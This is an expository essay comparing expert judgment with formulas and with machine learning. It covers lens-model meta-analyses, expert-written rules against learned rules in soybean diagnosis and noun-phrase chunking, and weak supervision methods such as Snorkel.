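*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. That was a working version, and the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

| Average | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge, *r*ₐ | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
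| Accuracy of the model of the judge, *G* · *R*ₑ | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Match, *G* | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability of the outcomes, *R*ₑ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Predictability of the judge, *R*ₛ | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unmodeled skill, *C* | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The experts and novices mostly had different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that the experts were worse at the same work. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives about 0.42 for the first part and 0.06 for the second, so roughly an eighth of their accuracy came from something other than a weighted sum of the recorded cues. Across all tasks, the second part is only about 0.02.

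This is so little that a formula can replace most judges without a loss of accuracy, but the experts come close to beating their models. Their *C* averaged 0.17, and they would need about 0.23 to match their models if their other averages stayed the same.

These figures probably understate what experts know. When a study gave no value for *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero. In most of the tasks, the experimenters also gave the judges a list of cues, leaving them little else to notice. When judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, *C* averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when they received them, and the model's lead was half as large.

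Kaufmann and Wittmann looked only at tasks that resembled real decisions and in which the judges got no feedback. The models beat the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, and their average lead across all 52 was 0.07. Their lead over experts was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so it may be zero. Their lead over novices was 0.12.

Correcting for measurement error increases the models' lead, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that uncorrected results underestimate the models. With the correction, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average lead at 0.23, though on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The lead was then larger for experts than for novices, so it is unclear whether replacing experts or replacing novices with models would improve judgments more.

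In some of the clearest cases of judges beating their models, clinicians estimated patients' IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests and beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17. Clinical experience doesn't explain this, because students beat their own models by 0.19.

### Broken legs

A hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. According to Dawes, nobody had found a clinician who did better, but the hospital stopped using the formula because it made obvious errors.

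Meehl described this problem in 1954. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, field and personality to give a 90% chance that the professor will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for a researcher to have included them, and there are too many other such facts to list. The ten-line triage rule fails in a similar way when it sends the pale, sweating 38-year-old to the waiting room.

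Such cases barely affect the correlations that a study measures. If they make up one patient in 200, a formula can miss every one of them and still beat the physician overall. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the lens model equation also gives equal weight to errors in both directions. In an emergency department, sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room is much worse than examining a healthy person too soon.

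Letting experts overrule the formula when it misses a decisive fact can add errors, because people tend to see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose the formula is right about 80% of ordinary patients, and five patients in 1,000 have a decisive fact that it misses. A physician overrules it for those five and for 45 others who only seem exceptional. Among the 45, the physician corrects nine mistakes and makes 36 new ones. Overruling is still worthwhile if the new mistakes only mean that 36 people see a doctor early and the five would otherwise have died, but not if all errors are equally bad. Dawes makes a similar point about admissions. A committee that makes an exception for one applicant's special talent has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

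### Cues that only an expert can perceive

A formula also needs somebody to supply its cues, and only an expert can see some of them. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long they had survived.

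The doctors' overall ratings had almost no relation to survival, but the features they recorded predicted survival when Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to the outcomes. The doctors saw features in the biopsies that mattered, but the formula was better at combining them.

This suggests that the expert and a formula could share the work. The emergency physician could record how pale each patient is on a scale from 1 to 5, and a formula could combine that number with age and pulse. But somebody would have to judge pallor for every patient, so the method would lose much of its cost advantage over direct judgment.

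### When intuition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often very good. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The available cues must reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn what the cues indicate. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

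Firefighting often meets both conditions, but picking individual stocks over the long term doesn't. A single job can include both kinds of work. An emergency physician soon finds out whether a patient in the department gets worse, but may never hear that someone sent home had a heart attack the next week.

Weather forecasters get regular, prompt feedback. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only one study in which experts and novices judged the same tasks. In that study, four forecasters predicted temperature and rain, and their models performed exactly as well as they did on all four tasks. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that good conditions produce judges whom a formula can't easily improve on.

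Other evidence complicates the condition about feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that people learned better when told the outcome after each judgment, but people did learn better when told how the cues related to the outcome. However, these experiments averaged only about 100 trials, while firefighters have years to learn.

Experts who meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions won't necessarily beat a formula, because the formula can often use the same regularities that the experts can learn. Karelaia and Hogarth found that, with other factors held constant, the models' lead was larger when outcomes were more predictable. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding whose judgments are worth imitating than for predicting whether an expert will beat a formula.

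### Formulas that experts write

Meehl's formulas got their weights from outcomes, and Goldberg's got them from experts' decisions. Experts didn't write either set of formulas, so these results don't show that a formula an expert writes would be as good, especially since experts often misjudge how much weight they give each factor.

The equation does give some idea of how good a written formula has to be. A written formula is as consistent as a fitted one, so its accuracy is *R*ₑ multiplied by its match with the best formula. In the earlier example, *R*ₑ was 0.7 and the physician's accuracy was about 0.55. To equal the physician's accuracy, a written formula would need a match of about 0.78. The formula fitted to the physician's decisions had a match of 0.9.

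Getting the weights wrong may do surprisingly little harm. If the right formula is 2*X* + *Y* and the physician writes *X* + 2*Y*, the match is 0.80, which is just enough. Getting a direction wrong does more harm. If the physician writes 2*X* − *Y*, the match falls to 0.60.

Leaving out cues can also lower the formula's accuracy. Suppose that four unrelated cues matter equally and the physician writes down only two. The match is then √(2/4), or 0.71, and the formula's accuracy is 0.50, below the physician's own. The loss is smaller if the missing cues correlate with the listed ones. These calculations assume a weighted sum, but many written artifacts use sharp cutoffs instead, such as "age > 40".

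Denver chose its police bullets using a formula that people wrote instead of fitting to data. In 1974 the police department wanted new handgun bullets that were better at stopping a person from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that they would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named three considerations, and ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the considerations, so the researchers weighted them equally. The formula picked a bullet that the experts rated as more effective than the existing one and less likely to injure people seriously, and the city adopted it.

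The policymakers produced a usable formula despite disagreeing about weights, because they had agreed on what to count. But the experts' ratings were the only evidence that the bullet was better, and a factor that nobody had named would not have affected the result. Most of the studies behind the lens model figures can't show how often experts leave out something important, because the researchers gave the judges a list of cues at the start.

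## Do machines learn more from experts' rules or from experts' decisions?

Nobody could compare the formula that picked Denver's police bullets with one fitted to the policymakers' own decisions, because the policymakers had never judged hundreds of bullets one by one. A direct comparison needs both rules that people wrote and cases that people decided for the same task. One program applies the rules, another learns from the decided cases, and both are tested on new cases.

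Few researchers have run this comparison. The program that learned from experts' decisions usually did better, but the margin ranged from less than one point to about 26. The written rules failed for different reasons in different tasks.

### Students who described their own grading

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, asked business students to rate lecturers, a task they knew well. Each invented lecturer had a mark from 0 to 4 on four qualities: teaching important concepts, teaching method, ability to interest students, and attitude toward them. The students gave about 95 of these lecturers an overall grade on the same scale, then wrote if-then rules meant to reproduce their own grades. Most spent less than 20 minutes on the grades and more than an hour on the rules.

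For each of the 14 students who finished, the researchers trained several models on 70% of the grades and tested them on the other 30%. They measured mean squared error, in which a miss by two grades counts four times as much as a miss by one.

| Source of the predicted grade | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the student's grades | 0.319 |
| Regression (a weighted sum) fitted to the grades | 0.533 |
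| OLM, a learning method that uses the order of the marks | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

The neural network beat the rules for all 14 students. The published averages are slightly too low, apparently because someone divided the 14 students' total by 15. The correct averages are about 0.34, 0.57, 0.59 and 1.36, and their order doesn't change.

The rules were surprisingly bad at predicting the grades the students gave. Those grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so giving every lecturer the average grade, whatever the lecturer's qualities, would have produced an error of about 0.98. Eight of the 14 students wrote rules with larger errors than that.

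One likely reason is that the students wrote only about 13 rules each, while four marks with five possible values allow 625 combinations. Another is that if-then rules express tradeoffs clumsily. In a weighted sum, a little more of one quality automatically makes up for a little less of another, but a rule writer has to spell out each tradeoff. The rules were also less consistent than the students' direct grades. When the students graded directly, 1.9% of pairs had one lecturer who was at least as good as the other on every quality but got a lower grade. When the grades came from the students' rules, 4.4% did.

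The experiment put written rules at a disadvantage in some ways. The students weren't experts, and the researchers treated their first drafts as final, whereas people who build real systems run a draft, look at its mistakes and revise it. The lecturers were invented, which may have given the students little reason to polish their rules. The models had only four qualities to learn about, so they could learn a lot from a few dozen examples. Also, only 14 of the 60 students who heard the introduction finished, and they may not be typical.

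### Diagnosing soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky published the best-known comparison in 1980. Plant pathologists described how they recognized 15 soybean diseases, and the researchers turned the descriptions into rules. A learning program produced a second set of rules from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers then used each set to diagnose 340 other cases.

Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the system scored a disease. Each of the pathologists' rules could have main conditions, which counted for 80% of the score, and supporting conditions, which counted for 20%. Within each group, the score was the average of how well the conditions held. Take a plant that has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August:

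| | Powdery mildew | Downy mildew |
|---|---|---|
| Main conditions | All hold: 1.00 | All but one hold: 0.86 |
| Supporting conditions | One of two holds: 0.50 | One of two holds: 0.50 |
| Score | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.79 |

The system ranks powdery mildew first. It also lists downy mildew as an alternative, because the list includes any disease that scores at least 0.65 and is within 0.2 of the top score.

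Downy mildew fails only one main condition, mildew on the *lower* surface of the leaves. According to Michalski and colleagues, if any main condition is missing, downy mildew is probably not the problem. But averaging lowers the score only slightly for the missing symptom, so downy mildew still scores 0.79 even though the description nearly rules it out.

| Result on the 340 cases | Pathologists' rules | Rules learned from diagnosed cases |
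|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules almost always put the right disease on a list of about three, but in a quarter of cases they ranked another disease above it. It's unclear how much of this was the pathologists' fault, because the researchers assumed the 80/20 split and used it for every disease. A better way of turning the same descriptions into numbers might have closed much of the gap.

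The researchers tried several formulas for combining conditions and chose the best one for each set of rules. They also set the minimum score by experiment, at 0.65 for the pathologists' rules and 0.80 for the learned ones. The lower minimum should have made it easier to reach a diagnosis with the pathologists' rules, yet they still left some cases undiagnosed. But if the researchers used the same 340 cases to choose these settings, both sets of results look better than they would on new plants.

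The learning program also had a lot of help from experts. Before it saw any cases, people who understood soybean diseases had drawn up a list of descriptors for the plants, 41 in the later version of the system. They chose features that mattered for diagnosis and that a grower could check without a microscope, and they decided which distinctions to record, such as whether leaf spots had yellow halos. Ben-David and Mandel object that the program also had other expert knowledge built in, so the study compared experts' rules with a mixture of expert knowledge and learning.

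The learned rules were accurate but sometimes odd. The rule for purple seed stain can be met in two ways, and the second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no check for purple. This works as long as no other disease in the collection fits the same description. A pathologist would be unlikely to write such a rule, and it could fail if a new seed disease reached Illinois.

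Other people have had trouble checking the results. In *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, worked through some of the pathologists' rules by hand. Using the public copy of the data, she couldn't reproduce the published results, even for simple rules. The test cases included 144 plants whose stems were recorded as both normal and fallen, and 39 recorded as having a canker color but no stem cankers. She concluded that someone had probably swapped "yes" and "no" in the column for fallen stems.

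After Edwards corrected the data, the pathologists' rules identified the right disease 83% of the time on average across the 15 diseases. Weighting each disease by its number of cases gives about 89%, compared with the published 96.9%. Edwards was comparing several versions of the rules and several ways of scoring them, so this wasn't an exact replication. She tested only the pathologists' rules in this analysis, so it doesn't show whether the learned rules would also have scored lower.

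Some of the disagreements were about the direction of an effect. The pathologists' rule for one root disease required less rain than normal, but all ten test cases of that disease in the public data had more rain than normal. For a leaf disease, the pathologists' rule and the learned rule required opposite rain conditions. Edwards couldn't tell whether the rule or the data was wrong. The 26-point gap in first choices is therefore good evidence that the learned rules ranked diseases better, but not a precise measure of how much better.

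### Estimated and counted probabilities

Experts can also write down probabilities. In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule, which combines how common each disease is with how often each symptom occurs in patients who have it. The team counted these frequencies in patient records. Other researchers at the time thought this was unnecessary because clinicians could estimate the numbers.

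Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues tested that idea in 1972 by running the program with clinicians' estimates in place of the counts. According to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the program performed significantly worse, and the team concluded that large surveys of patients were still needed.

An invented example shows how estimates can go wrong even when the clinician understands every symptom. Suppose appendicitis and harmless pain are equally likely before the examination. The patient has three findings that are each twice as common in appendicitis, and two that are each 2.5 times as common in harmless pain. If the findings are independent, the odds of appendicitis are

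(2 × 2 × 2) / (2.5 × 2.5) = 1.28,

which is a probability of 56%. A clinician who thinks that the first three findings are only 1.5 times as common in appendicitis gets odds of 0.54, or 35%. The clinician has the direction of all five findings right but puts the wrong disease first.

In a trial with 304 patients, the program with counted frequencies diagnosed more accurately than even the most senior clinicians. But it had learned from what was actually wrong with patients, which surgeons usually confirmed by operating. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians' estimates were worse training data than facts about patients, but not that they were worse than the clinicians' own diagnoses would have been.

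The clinicians also contributed more than estimates. De Dombal's team checked how consistently clinicians interpreted each finding, dropped those on which they differed widely, and defined the rest precisely. When the program moved to other hospitals, clinicians there understood some terms differently, and hospitals with different referral policies saw a different mix of diseases. Hasman warns that the program could become dangerous under such conditions. Counted frequencies depend on where they were counted, and using them elsewhere involved retraining clinicians.

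### Spending the same hours on rules or labels

In all these experiments, the two sides cost different amounts of work. Two studies at Johns Hopkins University allow a fairer comparison of effort. The task was to mark simple noun phrases in newspaper text, such as "the man" in "the man ran". Researchers scored the results with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of marked phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of correct phrases that the system finds):

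*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first study gave the best result for written rules. In *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai asked 11 students in an introductory course to write rules for marking phrases as homework. The students received 25,000 words of text with the phrases already marked. They wrote rules, ran them on the text, saw the mistakes in color and revised the rules. The students spent about six hours on average, and the best student's rules had an F-measure of 88.4 on new text. A learning program that used the same 25,000 words scored 89.0.

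The remaining difference came from rare phrases. Among types of phrase that appeared fewer than six times in the training text, the machine found 62.8% and the three best students' rules found 54.8%. Among more common types, the results were nearly equal, at 93.7% and 93.5%. The students had written 36 rules on average. When trained on a text eight times as long, the machine learned 500 rules and its score rose to 92.0. A person could write any one of those rules, but few people will write hundreds that each fix a handful of phrases.

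The machine made one mistake that none of the students' rules made. The test text contained many sentences about share prices that fell "1 3/8 to 51 1/2", a pattern that never occurred in the training text, and the machine marked the whole string as a single phrase.

But these students could check their rules against a large supply of text that somebody had to mark. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky gave annotators and rule writers the same 100 marked sentences and compared the two groups by time spent. Seven graduate students marked phrases in new sentences to train a learning program, while seventeen other students wrote rules.

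To choose which sentences the seven students should mark, the program trained three models on different parts of the data and picked the 50 sentences on which the models' predictions differed most. The students marked those, the program retrained, and the cycle repeated ten times. Each set of 50 took about 17 minutes. In simulation, this method needed about half as many sentences as marking the text in order.

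Marking phrases was more productive than writing rules at every point the researchers measured. The advantage was statistically significant from 100 minutes until at least two and a half hours. After that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion. The comparison favored the rule writers, because it included only the six best of them but all seven annotators, two of whom weren't native English speakers.

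The annotators had an advantage because the program directed them to the cases that were hardest for it to label, while the rule writers had only the original 100 sentences to learn from. A tool that showed rule writers the cases where their rules' output was least certain might have narrowed the gap. None of the annotators had formal training in linguistics, so the study provides little evidence about what a linguist could have written in the same time.

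The annotators' own mistakes limited what the machine could learn. On 100 test sentences, the annotators' F-measures ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and each trained system scored close to the person who had trained it. Ngai and Yarowsky also point out that two people's labels can be combined by putting them in one file, while their rule lists are much harder to merge because each rule acts on the results of the rules before it. Labels can also be reused when someone invents a better learning method, but a list of rules improves only when a person revises it.

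### Programs mined from an AI's work

Recent experiments make the distinction between rules and decisions less clear, because an AI can study thousands of decisions and write the rules itself. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) did this with customer service tasks, such as finding out why a caller's phone has no signal. They say their method learns from "expert traces", which are records of how an expert worked through each task. The expert was Kimi-K3, an AI model stronger than those it was teaching, and no human specialist took part.

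The method works as follows:

1. Kimi-K3 attempts 553 practice tasks, and the researchers keep the 539 records in which it succeeded.
2. A program cuts the records used for training into short segments and groups similar ones together.
3. A second AI model studies the groups and writes 37 small operations, such as checking whether a request meets company policy. A third writes 125 rules based on the records.
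4. A search starts from a program that the researchers wrote by hand. It adds, removes and moves rules and operations, and compares the resulting actions with those that Kimi-K3 took.
5. The finished program guides a weaker AI model, the student, or checks its actions.

The search scores each program as |*P*| + 100 × *d*, where |*P*| is the number of rules and *d* measures how far the program's actions are from the required ones. Lower scores are better, so an extra rule is worth keeping only if it reduces *d* by more than 0.01.

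These are the success rates for one student model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning:

| Treatment | Telecom support | Retail support | Finding the right software tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Further training on Kimi-K3's records | 47.4% | 72.8% | 44.2% |
| Hand-written program | 68.4% | 72.8% | 37.9% |
| Hand-written program, edited by an AI without the records | 75.4% | 77.2% | not tested |
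| Program mined from the records | 94.4% | 82.5% | 50.5% |

The hand-written program helped the student a lot on the telecom tasks. It makes the student follow the company's checklist in order and check the phone's settings before each repair. But on the other two kinds of task, the student did slightly better without it. The mined program was the best of the five treatments on all three kinds of task.

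Training the student directly on the same records did not improve its telecom score. This result reverses the older experiments, in which a learner did better than written rules. A written program was the best way to pass on the expert's procedure, provided its writer worked from hundreds of solved cases and tested each change.

The records may not account for the whole margin over the AI edits, such as the 19 points on telecom. The version without the records also lacked the 37 operations, and its search checked only whether a task succeeded, not how. Most of the results come from a single run, so gaps of a few points may be chance. The mined program also used about five to ten times as much computation per task as the student alone. On the retail and tool tasks, further training on the records worked slightly better than the program for a larger student.

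Bhat and colleagues exclude tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. Telecom support suits a program because a repair either restores the connection or doesn't, and the steps have a natural order. The method has no obvious way to check whether a legal brief is persuasive.

### Finding reasons for experts who give none

Kimi-K3 recorded its reasoning as it worked, but many experts leave only their decisions. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover useful reasoning from decisions alone. Its main experts were poker solvers, programs that calculate nearly perfect strategies without explaining them in words.

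The student, a language model with 8 billion parameters, sees a poker position and a rough description of what the solver does there, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations of why that would be right. The method then measures whether each explanation *z* helps the student predict the expert's action *y* in position *x*:

Δ = log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*).

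The first term uses the student's prediction after reading the explanation, and the second uses its prediction after reasoning for itself. Suppose the student gives the expert's action a probability of 20% when it reasons for itself. An explanation that raises this to 60% has a Δ of 1.10, and one that lowers it to 15% has a Δ of −0.29. The method keeps up to two explanations with the highest positive Δ, trains the student on them together with the solver's strategy, and repeats this for up to three rounds.

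The researchers compared this with plain imitation, in which the student learned the expert's actions without any reasoning. They also tried expert iteration, in which the student reasoned without knowing the answer and trained on the attempts that came closest to the expert's.

| Training method | Small poker game, cards not seen in training | Large poker game, new positions | New block-stacking tasks |
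|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8% |

The poker columns give the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the solver's strategy, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of blocks that a simulated robot put in the right place. For that task the experts were other AI models, and the student learned from their successful attempts.

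In the smallest game, plain imitation was good enough, probably because the student could memorize the solver's strategy. Explanations helped more when there were too many positions to memorize. Choosing explanations by Δ worked better than choosing them at random, so the benefit didn't come simply from having some text between the question and the answer.

LeAct finds explanations that make an expert's decisions easier to predict, as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did when they guessed what would influence people. Such explanations may be enough for training, but they can't reveal how an expert thinks, and a poker solver has no verbal reasons to reveal. The student model also needed a first set of explanations from a stronger AI model. The researchers reported each method's best round on the evaluation, which slightly inflates all the results.

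It is uncertain how well this would work with people, who, unlike a solver, can't give consistent answers for any number of positions. If the emergency physician labeled 1,000 records, a model could write explanations for each label and keep the most predictive ones. But some of those explanations would fit the physician's mistakes. And if nobody had recorded that a patient was pale, the model might explain the label "urgent" by another feature that happened to coincide with that label.

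### The right answers in the wrong order

In these studies, what experts wrote was often good at identifying the possible answers and the facts that mattered, but bad at choosing between the answers. The soybean rules are the clearest example. They listed the right disease in 96.9% of cases and ranked it first in 71.8%. The abdominal pain program is another example, because both versions used the same findings and diseases, and the program did worse when clinicians supplied the numbers. The noun phrase rules are an exception. They worked on common phrases but did worse than the machine because the students left out rare ones.

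This is compatible with the evidence from Dawes and others that weights hardly matter, because an overall correlation hides many mistakes about close cases. The formulas 2*X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y*, which correlated at 0.80 in the earlier example, would still rank two random patients' urgency in opposite orders about 20% of the time if both facts follow bell curves. An admissions office that only wants a reasonable group of students can accept that, but a diagnosis requires ranking one disease above its closest rivals.

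The harm this does in training depends on how a developer uses the rules. If the soybean rules labeled a million similar plants with their first choice, about 282,000 labels would be missing or wrong, and many of the errors would be systematic. If the rules only supplied a shortlist, a pathologist or a trained model would have to choose among about three diseases, and the list would include the right one in about 969,000 cases. The rules' errors would do more harm in reinforcement learning, which depends on the top of the ranking, where these rules were weakest.

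Experts could therefore let a program learn the weights from cases, as Einhorn's biopsy study also suggested. The soybean learner and the abdominal pain program both worked this way. Other systems extend the idea to labeling functions, which are short programs that each vote on a label or abstain. These systems learn how far to trust each function. The part that experts write can also guard against a learner's shortcuts. For example, a pathologist who read the learned rule for purple seed stain could add the word "purple" to it in a few seconds.

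None of these experiments compared rules that experienced specialists had spent months revising with a program trained on decisions the same specialists made in the same number of hours. The students' first drafts did much worse than machine learning, but students who could test and correct their rules on a large sample nearly matched it. Some of the apparent limit on what experts can write may therefore come from how rarely they are shown their mistakes.

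## Can a learner become better than the code that taught it?

The pathologists' soybean rules put the wrong disease first, or gave no diagnosis, in 28% of cases. A system trained on labels from these rules can do better than the rules if their mistakes are hard to learn, or if it has another source of information that contradicts those mistakes.

### Errors that average out

Suppose two hospitals each train a system on a program's labels, and 20% of the labels at each hospital are wrong. At St. Mary's, a software fault flips 20% of the labels at random. At Northside, the program labels everyone correctly except frail patients who have fallen, who make up 20% of all patients. They all need a doctor immediately, but the program has no rule for falls, so it labels them "can wait".

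A simple learner gives each new patient the label that most similar patients had. At St. Mary's, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, most of the labels in a group of five similar patients will be wrong about 5.8% of the time. For a group of 25, the chance is about 1 in 2,700. With enough data, the learner can therefore be right about nearly every patient.

At Northside, all 25 similar patients who fell have the same wrong label. The learner copies this error and stays at 80% accuracy however many records it gets. Testing the two learners against their programs' labels would make the Northside learner look better, because it agrees with all of its labels while the nearly perfect learner at St. Mary's agrees with only 80%.

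Averaging also explains why a formula fitted to a psychologist's ratings can beat the psychologist. Code always gives the same answer for the same input, so none of its errors are random, but they can still average out if the learner can't tell which cases they affect. Suppose Northside fixes its program by having it search the nurses' notes for the word "fall", which misses notes that say "slipped". A learner that gets only age and vital signs can't learn that distinction. If most of the labels for a group of frail patients are correct, it learns the majority label for the whole group.

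### Rules that vote

Developers can also combine several imperfect rules in the hope that the rules make different mistakes. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does this with labeling functions written by experts, a method called data programming.

One of the tasks Snorkel was tested on was to find sentences in medical papers that say a chemical causes a disease. One labeling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes yes if the chemical comes first, votes no if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word isn't there. Other functions look up the pair in a database. Snorkel runs all the functions on unlabeled examples, estimates how accurate each function is, and combines the votes into a probability for each label. It then trains a neural network on those probabilities.

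Snorkel doesn't need any correct answers to estimate the accuracies, because it can infer them from how often the functions agree. Suppose three functions vote yes or no on every case and make their mistakes independently. Their accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but nobody knows this. They will agree at these rates:

| Pair | Share of cases in which they agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
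| First and second | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 | 0.24 |
| First and third | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Second and third | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 | 0.08 |

If two independent functions have accuracies *a* and *b*, their agreement minus their disagreement is (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Multiplying the two numbers that involve the first function, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels out the other functions:

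(2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36.

So 2*a*₁ − 1 is 0.6 and *a*₁ is 0.8, assuming the function is better than chance. Snorkel fits a fuller probability model to the votes, but it relies on the same agreements.

Now suppose the first function says yes and the other two say no. If yes and no are equally common overall, the probability of yes is

(0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.096 / 0.180 = 0.53.

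A majority vote would have labeled this case "no." Snorkel trains the network on the 0.53 itself, so a case this uncertain has little influence in either direction.

### Functions with the same blind spot

The calculation depends on the functions making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if one person wrote them all. Suppose a Northside physician writes three functions. Each is correct for 95% of the patients who didn't fall, with independent errors, but none accounts for falls, so all three are wrong for the 20% of patients who fell. Each function's true accuracy is 76%, but the method estimates it at 96% because the functions always agree on the patients who fell.

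Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example with ten functions. Five are right 99% of the time and make independent mistakes. The other five are right only 50% of the time but always agree with each other. A model that assumes independence rates the five useless functions as 100% accurate and the five good ones as 50% accurate.

Snorkel can look for correlated functions and adjust for them, which helps with near-duplicates. When the researchers pooled 125 functions by different people, modeling the correlations gave better results than any one person's functions. But modeling correlations can't expose a mistake that all the functions share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that disagreements between sources reveal how their errors differ, but not what error they have in common. They construct two situations in which each source produces the same labels. A learner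 trained on one of the sources ends up better than that source in one situation and worse in the other, and telling the situations apart requires some knowledge of the right answers.

### How many correct labels the rules are worth

Ratner and colleagues tested whether writing functions is a good use of time. They invited 15 researchers, most with backgrounds in biomedical fields or data mining, to a workshop. The participants spent seven hours learning to use Snorkel, including 2.5 hours writing functions to find married couples in news articles. Ratner and colleagues then compared the resulting models with models trained on seven hours of hand labeling, about 2,500 labels at ten seconds each.

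The participants' models had an average F-measure of 30.4, against 20.9 for hand labeling. Scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7 across the 14 participants who wrote functions, and eight of them matched or beat the hand-labeled models. But the hand labels came from crowd workers, and recognizing a married couple takes no biomedical expertise. The study is good evidence that writing functions can be efficient, but it doesn't show that experts' functions teach a model more than the same experts' decisions would.

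The trained networks sometimes outperformed the functions. All 33 functions for the chemical task abstained on a sentence about a patient who developed muscle weakness after taking magnesium, but the network correctly marked it as cause and effect. Across the task, the network found 54.3% of the true cases, while the combined votes found 30.4%. It also raised more false alarms, but its F-measure was higher, at 45.3 against 38.5. On the task about married couples, the network scored slightly worse than the votes, at 54.2 against 57.4.

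Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weaker Than You Think* that such methods owe much of their apparent success to a small set of correct labels, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without any correct labels, the methods they tested on eight English-language datasets were no better than the rules' own labels. It was usually better to train on the correct labels directly. On most of the classification tasks, this was true once there were more than about ten per class. With 50 per class, learning from the rules first improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

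They also found that a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text fitted the correct labels better than the rules' labels early in training, even though it was trained only on the rules' labels. Later, it drifted toward the rules. A model that had learned from little text fitted the rules' mistakes from the start. Correct labels helped most when many of them contradicted the rules, and were much less useful when over 70% agreed with the rules. This suggests that experts should spend their time on cases the rules get wrong, as they do with ripple-down rules.

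Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the usual test datasets are too easy. They reproduced the earlier results, then tried tasks with more classes or more specialized content. For each task, they looked for the number of correct labels at which the rules stopped adding anything. Dividing by the number of classes makes the results easier to compare with those of Zhu and colleagues:

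| Task | Classes | Correct labels needed to match the rules | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' banking questions | 77 | over 1,000 | over 13 |
| Product reviews | 31 | over 1,000 | over 32 |
| Chemical and protein interactions, original functions | 10 | about 800 | about 80 |
| Chemical and protein interactions, improved functions | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 |
| Unfair terms of service | 9 | over 200, all they had | over 22 |

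For the banking questions, a thousand labels may be only slightly more than the ten per class in the earlier study. The rules were worth much more for the chemistry task, and improving them with a neuroscience PhD student's advice doubled their value. Zhang and colleagues also used an easier test, counting the rules as useful if rules plus correct labels beat correct labels alone. For some tasks, the people writing the functions had studied 250 other labeled examples, which the totals don't include.

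A simple majority vote did about as well as weighting the votes by Snorkel's estimated accuracies. As with Dawes's formulas, choosing what to count seems to matter more than choosing the weights.

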